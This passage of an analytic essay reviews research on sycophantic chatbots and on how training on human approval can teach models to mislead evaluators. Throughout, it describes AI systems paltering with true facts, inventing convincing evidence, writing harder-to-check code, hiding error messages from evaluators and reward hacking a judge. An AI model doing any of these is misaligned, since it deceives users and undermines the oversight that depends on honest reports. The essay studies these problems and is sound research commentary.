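A model can mislead an evaluator without saying anything false. Suppose someone is unsure whether flu shots are dangerous. On the day they ask, one news story reports a study that found no harm and another reports a child's severe allergic reaction. A model that mentions only the second story has told the truth. If it makes the same kind of choice every day, the person may come to believe that flu shots are dangerous, even though they started with no false belief for the model to pander to. The counting proof counts only false answers, so it would not include this damage.

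### A chatbot that picks facts to please a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of conversation to explain "delusional spirals", in which people become dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after long exchanges with a chatbot. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300.

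In the simulation, vaccines are safe, but the user doesn't know it. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which varies with their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two new facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
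3. The chatbot reports one fact to the user.
4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability.

The researchers set how often the chatbot is sycophantic in step 3, from never to always. The rest of the time, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly. When sycophantic, an inventing chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, true or not, while a factual chatbot reports whichever of the two real facts best supports that opinion. Neither chatbot is set up to steer the user toward a particular belief.

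Each conversation lasts 100 rounds, and the user starts at 50/50. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how many made the user at least 99% sure of the falsehood at some point.

Their first user is naive, and assumes that the chatbot always picks facts at random. For this user, each fact multiplies or divides the odds of the falsehood by 1.5, as the study reports did in the previous section. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, the user must hear 12 more facts for it than against it. The simulation's settings are simple enough to calculate how often that happens:

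| How often the chatbot is sycophantic | Naive user, inventing chatbot | Naive user, factual chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10% of the time | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| Always | 50% | 15% |

Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50–70% of the time. A chatbot that makes up facts and is always sycophantic gives the user no information about vaccines, so the user ends up sure of whichever side they happened to favour early on, which is the wrong side half the time.

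The factual chatbot's results are more surprising because everything it reports is true. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, an always sycophantic factual chatbot can report a fact that suggests they are 64% of the time, because only one of its two facts has to suggest danger. An impartial chatbot would do so 40% of the time. When the user says vaccines are safe, the sycophantic chatbot reports a fact that suggests danger only 16% of the time.

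When the user is at 50/50, these two effects cancel, and the odds of the falsehood are multiplied by 1 on average, as in the fair game of the previous section. But once chance has moved the user towards the falsehood, they state it more often and hear more facts in its favour. Each time they state it, the odds of the falsehood are multiplied by 1.2 on average. The limit on misleading a rational evaluator no longer holds, because the user is wrong about how the chatbot chooses what to report. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes a case of the same problem, in which examples chosen to fit a user's guess raise the user's confidence without telling them anything new.

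The simulation also included a chatbot that invents claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. If it always did so, about 23% of naive users would become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with 50% for a sycophantic chatbot that invents claims to suit the user. Much of the harm from invention therefore comes from tailoring the claims to the user's opinion.

### Users who know about sycophancy

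The second user, who is informed, knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and how a sycophantic chatbot would choose its reports, but not how often this one is sycophantic. At first they consider every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and they revise both this estimate and their belief about vaccines as they talk.

The informed user becomes deluded far less often. The researchers' graphs of delusion rates run up to 60% for naive users and 1.5% for informed users. The limit from the previous section explains why the informed user's rates are low. An informed user's picture of the chatbot is right on average, so if they start at 50/50, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy they consider possible. The chance can be somewhat higher at particular rates of sycophancy.

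Informed users were still significantly more likely to become deluded with a chatbot that invented facts and was sycophantic 10% to 50% of the time than with an impartial one. At higher rates, they quickly noticed the constant agreement and stopped trusting the reports. With a factual chatbot, delusion was significantly more common at every rate from 20% upwards.

For informed users, the factual chatbot was thus more dangerous than the one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that its sycophancy is harder to detect, and the settings support this. When an informed user states the false opinion, an always sycophantic chatbot that invents facts supports it 100% of the time, which soon looks suspicious. The factual chatbot supports it 64% of the time, because both of its facts point the other way the rest of the time. That is much closer to the 40% the user would expect from an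 impartial source. Forcing a model to tell the truth protects naive users but makes the remaining bias harder for informed users to see.

### What the simulation says about the existing-errors argument

Neither user starts with a false belief, so in the narrow sense of "error" the simulation is a counterexample to the existing-errors argument. A defender can reply that the naive user wrongly trusts a biased source to be impartial. This is an error in the wide sense, and the naive user's results depend on it. The informed user doesn't make this mistake, and their results are close to what the argument predicts.

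The size of the harm depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Someone who never talks to a chatbot stays at 50/50 and never becomes 99% sure of anything. By that standard, even an impartial chatbot looks harmful, because chance produces a misleading run of facts for 0.7% of naive users. But after 100 rounds, about 98% of naive users lean towards the truth with the impartial chatbot, and about 85% do with a factual chatbot that is always sycophantic, so both also look better than no chatbot. It is fairer to compare the two chatbots with each other, since they had the same facts to report. Sycophancy raises the share of naive users who end up on the wrong side from about 2% to about 15%.

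A user who realizes that a chatbot nearly always agrees with them is harmed mostly by what they fail to learn. They will discount what it says and stay close to 50/50. This keeps them from believing the falsehood, but an impartial chatbot would have taught them the truth.

Chandra and colleagues argue that even small increases matter when many people use a chatbot, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is a good reason to worry about users, but it matters less for training, where a few deluded evaluators in a thousand would hardly change a reward model. However, an evaluator may approve an answer after only leaning slightly towards it, so the simulation's 99% threshold understates how often feedback could go wrong.

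The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes that real beliefs are more complicated than a choice between two options, and that nobody knows how often such spirals happen to real people. Despite the headline's claim of formal proof, the study is a simulation. It shows that choosing which true facts to present can mislead a rational person, but how often this happens depends on settings the researchers chose as plausible.

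### True statements in conversations with real people

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on people. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, rated how likely it was to be true, and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

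When the researchers let GPT-4o argue for the theory by any means, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.55 points. The instruction made little difference when it argued against the theory. Belief fell by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 without it.

This is good evidence that truth constrains a persuader, but part of the improvement came from the 15% or so of conversations in which the chatbot failed to argue for the conspiracy. Often it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it kept 64% of the effect it had without the rule. About 6% of its checked claims were still false, but belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate.

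Costello and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context or place two true claims side by side to imply a false third. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models slant accurate facts to serve a goal, draws on older research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect what people conclude. A fact-checker who marks each sentence separately would miss all of these techniques.

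Models also mislead people with true statements without being told to avoid falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports on conversations in which a person or a language model tried to persuade someone to choose an answer. The models made true but misleading statements in 37% of their conversations, and the human persuaders did so in 25% of theirs. The models made false statements more often, in 51% of conversations. But apart from flattery, true but misleading statements were the only tactic with a clear independent link to success, and were associated with 1.58 times the odds of it. This is a correlation, and persuaders may have used such statements most when they already had a good case.

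In these experiments a researcher told the model which side to take, which doesn't happen in training on approval. Such training would produce paltering only if evaluators preferred answers that leave out unwelcome facts, which is likely where a full answer would contradict their beliefs. The incentive to palter would also grow if developers penalized false statements more effectively than misleading ones.

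### Persuading by interpretation

Someone who has all the facts can still be misled about what they mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses a persuader who can explain the data but can't change or hide it. The paper assumes that the listener compares this explanation with their own and adopts whichever gives the data the higher probability.

In their example, an entrepreneur has founded five companies. The first two failed and the last three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and at first considers every chance of success from 0 to 100% equally likely. In reality, the chance was the same for all five companies. An investor who accepts this explanation should put the sixth company's chance at 57%.

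The entrepreneur says something changed after the second company, so only the last three count. Using just those three successes, the investor would estimate an 80% chance of success. The false explanation also fits the results better, giving the observed sequence a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% for a constant chance of success. The investor therefore adopts the false explanation and becomes far too optimistic, without having heard anything false about the companies' results.

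The investor's mistake is to ignore that the entrepreneur chose the moment of change after seeing the results. Suppose the investor had started with a 90% probability that the chance was constant, and had split the remaining 10% evenly among the four points at which it could have changed. The results are five times as likely under the entrepreneur's story as under a constant chance, but that story started at 2.5% against 90%, so a constant chance would still be about seven times as likely. An investor who skips this step reasons badly but had no false belief about the sixth company beforehand, so this is another error only in the wide sense.

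Interpretation has a limit, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call the trade-off between fit and movement. An explanation that fits the data well makes the data unsurprising, so the data shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. Making one free throw can't convince anybody that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because plenty of players make free throws and the event needs no special explanation.

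The trade-off can be written as a bound. By the rules of probability, a listener's new belief in a claim equals their starting belief multiplied by

(chance of the data if the claim is true) / (chance of the data overall)

The top of this fraction is at most 1. The bottom is the fit of the persuader's explanation, which has to be at least as high as the fit of the listener's own explanation, or the listener won't adopt it. So

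new belief ≤ starting belief / fit of the listener's own explanation

Suppose an evaluator gives a false claim a probability of 5%. If the known facts have a 50% chance under the evaluator's own explanation, no reinterpretation can raise the claim's probability above 10%. If the facts have a 10% chance, the maximum is 50%, and if they have a 5% chance, there is no limit.

This protects an evaluator who can explain the facts well, but more data can make an evaluator easier to mislead. If a coin is fair, any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so a false explanation can easily fit the sequence better than the true one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam expect false explanations to do best where outcomes are largely random, as in financial markets. They also find that a persuader does better by sending each listener a private message than by addressing everyone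 at once, because people differ in their starting beliefs and in the explanations they already have. This applies to chatbots, since they talk to each user privately.

### An experiment on explanations

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with pairs of people, an investor and an adviser. Both saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of the last ten years. They knew the company had changed its chief executive once in that time and that its chance of success had been constant under each chief executive. The investor earned more for accurately estimating the chance under the current one. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was accurate, some if it was high and some if it was low, and the investor didn't know which kind they had.

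Advisers sent an explanation that gave the year the chief executive changed and the chances of success before and after the change. Only the last number mattered to the investor, but an adviser could use the other two to make it more believable. In the researchers' example, the change really came in year 6 and the current chance of success is 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate says the change came in year 3, which credits the new chief executive with more of the good years. The adviser then puts the current chance at 72% and lowers the old chief executive's figure to match.

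Advisers did adjust their stories in this way. Investors with a biased adviser ended up further from the truth than those with an honest one, and stories that fitted the record better influenced them more. This was true even when investors knew that the adviser had no private information, in which case a purely strategic investor would have ignored the adviser.

In another part of the experiment, investors saw the true explanation next to an adviser's and had to pick the one closer to the truth. They picked the adviser's 49% of the time, so they found it hard to recognize the truth from the record alone. Some of the advisers were honest, so this figure isn't the success rate of deliberate deception.

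The experiment supports the theory's main assumption and its trade-off. It also suggests that attitudes can be easy to change when people have no firm explanation of their own, which counts against step 5 of the existing-errors argument. But the investors were judging an imaginary company from only ten data points. Someone judging an answer about flu shots can draw on other knowledge, and would find some explanations absurd however well they fitted the data.

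A language model can also search for persuasive wording automatically. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) had one model write descriptions of an estate agent and a clothing brand, used a model to predict how readers' beliefs would change, and kept revising the descriptions to strengthen the predicted effect. People reacted in the predicted direction, but less strongly and less consistently than predicted. Reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores is a similar search, so it might find effective ways to frame the facts even if nobody asks for them.

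### Accurate stories and their audience

The best evidence on the scale of the problem comes from social media rather than AI. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Watts and Rand estimated how vaccine-related links affected American Facebook users' intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They measured in survey experiments how much different stories changed people's intentions, used the results to predict the effect of about 13,000 links, and combined these predictions with data on how many people had seen each link.

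Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. A flagged link did more harm to each person who saw it, but few people saw one. Unflagged stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on the site, including a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination.

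Stories like this could be accurate but misleading, because a headline about one death leaves out the millions of people who had no serious reaction. The estimate covers stated intentions rather than actual vaccinations, and it depends on predictions for links that the researchers didn't test. Some unflagged stories were also inaccurate, since fact-checkers can't check everything. But the gap is large enough that a moderate error in the predictions wouldn't reverse it.

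Something similar could happen in training if developers penalize false statements. Few falsehoods will then reach evaluators, while selective but true answers will pass every factual check and may become common. Selective answers could then do more total damage to feedback than false ones, although each is less persuasive. Nobody has measured this for AI training.

### Competing sources

An optimist can answer that evaluators rarely depend on one source. If a model leaves out an important fact, a rival has a reason to mention it.

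Barron and Fries found that when advisers had to compete with an explanation that fitted the record well, they made their own explanations fit better and their claims less biased. In theory, though, competition does not always favour the truth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that it pushes persuaders towards explanations that fit the data too well. These explanations make the data unsurprising, so listeners learn little from it and stay close to their starting beliefs. Even a persuader who wants listeners to hold correct beliefs may do better with a false explanation that fits well than with a true one that fits badly.

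That result partly supports the existing-errors argument. If competition keeps evaluators near their starting beliefs, it will be hard for models to give them new errors, and most of the damage will come from errors they already hold. But competition will also make those errors harder to correct.

Truth may have a greater advantage in what people share. Costello and colleagues also asked participants to draft a social media post before and after the conversation. Where the chatbots followed their instructions, arguing against a conspiracy had about three times as much effect on what people were willing to post as arguing for it, although beliefs moved by similar amounts. People seem to be more careful about what they share than about what they believe.

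An evaluator who compares two answers is in a weaker position than someone following a public debate, because the answers often come from the same model and may leave out the same fact. The evaluator can then choose the better answer without noticing what is missing.

### Disclosure of what a model is trying to do

Another reply is to tell people about the model's aims, which would turn naive users into informed ones. Whether this works seems to depend on what they are told.

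Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it using facts and evidence. The chatbot shifted support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when participants saw no notice. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no difference (the shift was 13.1 points). Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with a chatbot, but this result suggests the rule will do little to make chatbots less persuasive.

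A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. The shift fell to 6.3 points, so disclosing the chatbot's intent removed about half of the effect. Disclosure may work less well once people get used to such notices. The researchers also chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive.

The result was less encouraging in Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, where people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Barron and Fries also tried three changes intended to protect investors from biased advisers,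 and none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

The difference is likely because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice told people exactly what the chatbot would do, including its attempt at concealment. A general statement that an adviser has an interest leaves people to work out how it affects the advice. But the studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

It is also unclear what an honest notice would contain for a model trained on approval, which may have no hidden instruction to reveal. The nearest equivalent is a warning that the model tends to agree with people. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, knowing this cut delusion from as much as 50% to 1.5% or less. Real people may not use the warning as well. Two of the best-known victims of delusional spirals, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them but continued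 to spiral.

### Asking for the other side

An evaluator can also ask the model for the case against its answer. For example, suppose a naive user in Chandra and colleagues' settings voices the two opinions in turn, whatever they currently believe. If the chatbot always invents support for the latest opinion, its reports cancel out and the user returns to 50/50 after every second round, so they don't become deluded, but they learn nothing.

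A factual chatbot that is always sycophantic finds a suitable fact 84% of the time when asked to support the truth, but only 64% of the time when asked to support the falsehood. Over many rounds, the user moves towards the truth exactly as fast, on average, as with an impartial chatbot. Asking for both sides therefore removes the bias from selection, provided that the facts are real and the user asks for each side equally often.

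People have done less well in experiments. In Recchia and colleagues' study, AI-written arguments for both answers did not clearly improve participants' overall accuracy. Corrections worked better in Costello and colleagues' study. GPT-4o, with no rule against lying, first argued for a conspiracy theory. In a second conversation, participants were told that it had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 15.4 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

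That correction rebutted specific falsehoods. If the first chatbot had made only true statements, a corrector would have to know which facts it had left out. An evaluator who finds nothing wrong with an answer also has little reason to ask for a correction.

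## Answers that cause errors because they are hard to check

Evaluators often judge answers to questions they have never thought about. Someone who opens a long computer program for the first time has no belief about whether it works, so a model has no opinion to match or overturn. If the evaluator approves a faulty program, they formed the mistaken belief that it works while reading it.

How often this happens depends on the answer as well as the evaluator. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If an answer contains a fault that takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of missing it in V minutes is

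exp(−V/κ)

Suppose an evaluator has ten minutes to find a fault in a program. If the fault takes five minutes to find on average, they miss it 14% of the time. If the model writes the program in a more tangled way and the average rises to 20 minutes, they miss it 61% of the time, with the same knowledge and time. Training on approval could therefore produce more false approvals just by making answers harder to check.

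### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this idea. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes to judge the answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need 15 minutes to read. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases. The reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programming evaluators were computing or electronics students. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

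The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each.

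| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved: before → after | All judgements mistaken: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's summary gives the rises in false approvals as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, a wrong answer became about 60% more likely to be approved in both cases. The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first setting, evaluators judged the trained model's answers correctly less than half the time.

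Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. By Lijo's formula, the change is what we would expect if the average time needed to find a fault had risen from about 7 minutes to about 13. Evaluators would then have needed about 15 minutes per program to return to the earlier rate of false approvals.

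In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its programs were more tangled, and even wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, while the untrained model's program, which was easier for evaluators to fault, passed 58.3%.

### What was wrong with the reading task

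*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious problems with this experiment. The training software had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens, which left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model saw the question, the two choices and the argument, but not the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't know the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little except sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

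They then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up.

Chandna and colleagues' follow-up doesn't support their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the misleading behaviour in this setting. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing but did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference.

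The original authors replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate. They wanted to imitate people who can't check a long article in the time they have, and they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They added that developers with little computing power often shorten texts. The point about evaluators is fair, since three minutes with a long passage may be little better than not seeing it. But it doesn't explain why the passage was also cut for the model in training, and the paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning the cuts.

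The re-examination did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the wrong answers that the retrained model still gives. It also retrained a model in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

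Wen and colleagues' study still shows that real people with limited time approved many more wrong answers after a model had trained on a reward that couldn't detect the errors. They also trained models directly on correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. But the reading task no longer shows how much ordinary training misleads people. If a model can work out the right answer and the reward depends on it, being right may be the easiest way to win approval.

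A capable model can still learn to mislead its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The judge read the whole problem and all of the visible solution. Accuracy rose to about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge grew worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The same model reached 77% when a computer checked its final answers, so it could have done better. This is cleaner evidence than the reading task, though the judge was an AI model and people might have noticed different faults.

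### Judging from an incomplete record

More time helps an evaluator only if the evidence is available. The earlier example of an empty activity log comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which also shows how an agent can learn during training to exploit missing evidence.

Suppose an agent has to install a piece of software. The installation works 60% of the time. A success is worth 10, and a failure with an error message is worth −10. A failure with the message hidden is worth −15 because it takes longer to fix, and its log doesn't mention the installation. The agent may also leave such a log if it never tried, which is worth 0. The evaluator thinks this is more likely and gives a hidden failure a 20% chance, so they value a log that doesn't mention the installation at 0.2 × (−15), or −3.

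| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |
| Tries and shows any error | 2 | 2 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0 | 4.8 |

The last figure is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−3). Training on this evaluator's feedback teaches the agent to hide its errors, although the evaluator would rather see them.

Training also makes the 20% figure outdated, because once an agent always tries and always hides its failures, a silent log always means a hidden failure. In this example, hiding would stop helping the agent only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds, so that a silent log looked worse than an error message. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved would see the true values, but the paper calls that case unrealistic.

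The paper's main theorem covers such cases in general, provided that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If the best-scoring behaviour isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't get the best score, then training produces at least one of two faults. In the first, evaluators overrate the agent's work by more than they would overrate the best behaviour. In the second, the agent does worse work to avoid being underrated. The second fault can arise when evaluators are too suspicious. An agent whose evaluator distrusts silent logs may fill them with detail that nobody wants. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting reporting on past work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

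A developer who knows what the evaluator would believe after seeing each possible log can correct for the evaluator's incomplete view. This correction produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information to identify what the evaluator wanted. In real work, developers rarely know an evaluator's beliefs in that much detail.

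### Why a quiz would miss these errors

Like the robot claw that only appeared to hold the ball, these cases refute the argument that existing errors limit the damage, if "error" means a false belief someone already holds. Evaluators in the reading task presumably had no opinion about the passages beforehand, so a quiz would have revealed no false beliefs, yet they approved up to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. Research on stubbornness mostly concerns opinions people already hold, so we can learn little from it about questions on which they have none.

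In the wide sense the argument still holds, but the limit it sets depends on the answers being evaluated as well as on the evaluator. In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers approved 30% of the wrong programs a model wrote before training and 48% of those it wrote afterwards. A developer who had measured the limit before training would have put it 18 percentage points too low. The relevant error rate is for the answers the trained model will give, which don't exist until training has begun.

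### How much wrong work passes now

Recent studies suggest roughly how high the limit is with current models and ordinary tools. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches (changes to a program) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Opus, the largest of the three, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort. Haiku, the smallest, accepted 78% and 51%. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct patches.

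These patches were harder to fault than most wrong code because the researchers had selected ones that passed the usual tests. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so the reviewers may have had good reason to accept some of them. The review still helps filter out wrong patches. About 17% of the Django patches that pass the usual tests fail the stricter ones. A reviewer that accepts 45% of these wrong patches and rejects 9% of the correct ones would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted to about 9%. The review looks worse as a source of reward, because a model trained on its verdicts would be rewarded for nearly half of its plausible but wrong patches.

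People also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI panel's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people used web searches to check single sentences from the Gemini model's answers. They spent a little over two minutes on each sentence and were right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker.

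People may also fail to slow down when an answer is wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people correcting AI-generated labels spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong ones and 55 on right ones. Those who spent more time on the task were more accurate.

A reliable model may not solve the problem, because people have less reason to check its work. In Lijo's theory, a well-informed checker weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed fault. As long as checking is worthwhile, faults get through at a rate of

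κ / (c − R)

where c is the cost of a missed fault in minutes and R is the cost of repairing one that the checker finds. If a missed fault costs 600 minutes, a repair costs 10 and a fault takes 5 minutes to find on average, about 0.85% of answers get through with a fault. The model's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a more accurate model saves checking time without reducing the faults that get through, until it is accurate enough that checking no longer pays. But if faults take four times as long to find, four times as many get through.

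A checker who trusts the model too much misses more errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check drafts, each containing nine figures, against company filings. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when it was told the true error rate of the model that wrote the drafts. When it was told that the error rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per draft, and 22.5% of drafts went through with a wrong figure. The study used only one AI reviewer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

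### Help from AI critics

Developers can give evaluators an AI critic that looks for faults. If the critic works, evaluators find faults faster, and it can also check material that people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI reviews of published papers said the AI had found problems in the papers' code. One of them said a human reviewer would not have opened that code.

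Critics can also raise false objections. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured the share of AI reviewers' objections to clean copies of papers that were clearly false. The share was below 10% for most systems, but one reached 22.7% on machine-learning papers.

Evaluators' accuracy also depends on what the critic shows them. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was least confident about. People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected were right 73.3% of the time, and they did no worse when the AI's own verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people a great deal when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, with no clear overall gain. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the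 rest to several people with search results and quotations. It was right 91.3% of the time, more than either the AI or people alone.

In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help. Search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and a version that included the AI's verdict and confidence lowered it.

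A debate gives the evaluator a critic of each side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, chosen so that about half would start with a mistaken general view. After people read a debate between two AI models, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others, did not help. People who started out less confident gained more from debate, so it may be especially useful on questions where evaluators have no firm opinion. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

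These studies test critics that nobody has trained to win over a particular judge. Kenton and colleagues did train one, in the mathematics experiment described above. A single model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to training on checked answers. Accuracy held up as training continued, which matters more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

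The gain depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms kept getting longer, and the judge, which favoured length, rejected almost every solution, right or wrong. The limit prevented this, but it also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle fault.

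## How reinforced beliefs carry over into later rounds of training

The counting proof assumes that pandering leaves an evaluator's beliefs as they were. That may be roughly true for one round of training, but developers rarely do only one. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new training. If each version makes people surer of their mistakes, or gives them new ones, the next version learns from worse feedback. An evaluator who was wrong about 50 questions in 1,000 at the start might be wrong about 80 a few versions later, and the limit on the damage would rise from 5% to 8%.

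### What agreement does to people's beliefs

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed something a user had done or was considering 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

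They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves more in the right, by 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those whose behaviour was criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose behaviour was endorsed.

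Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher and said they were more likely to come back for more advice. Training on their ratings would therefore have rewarded the replies that made them surer of themselves. Believing that a person had written the reply did not change its effect on participants' judgement.

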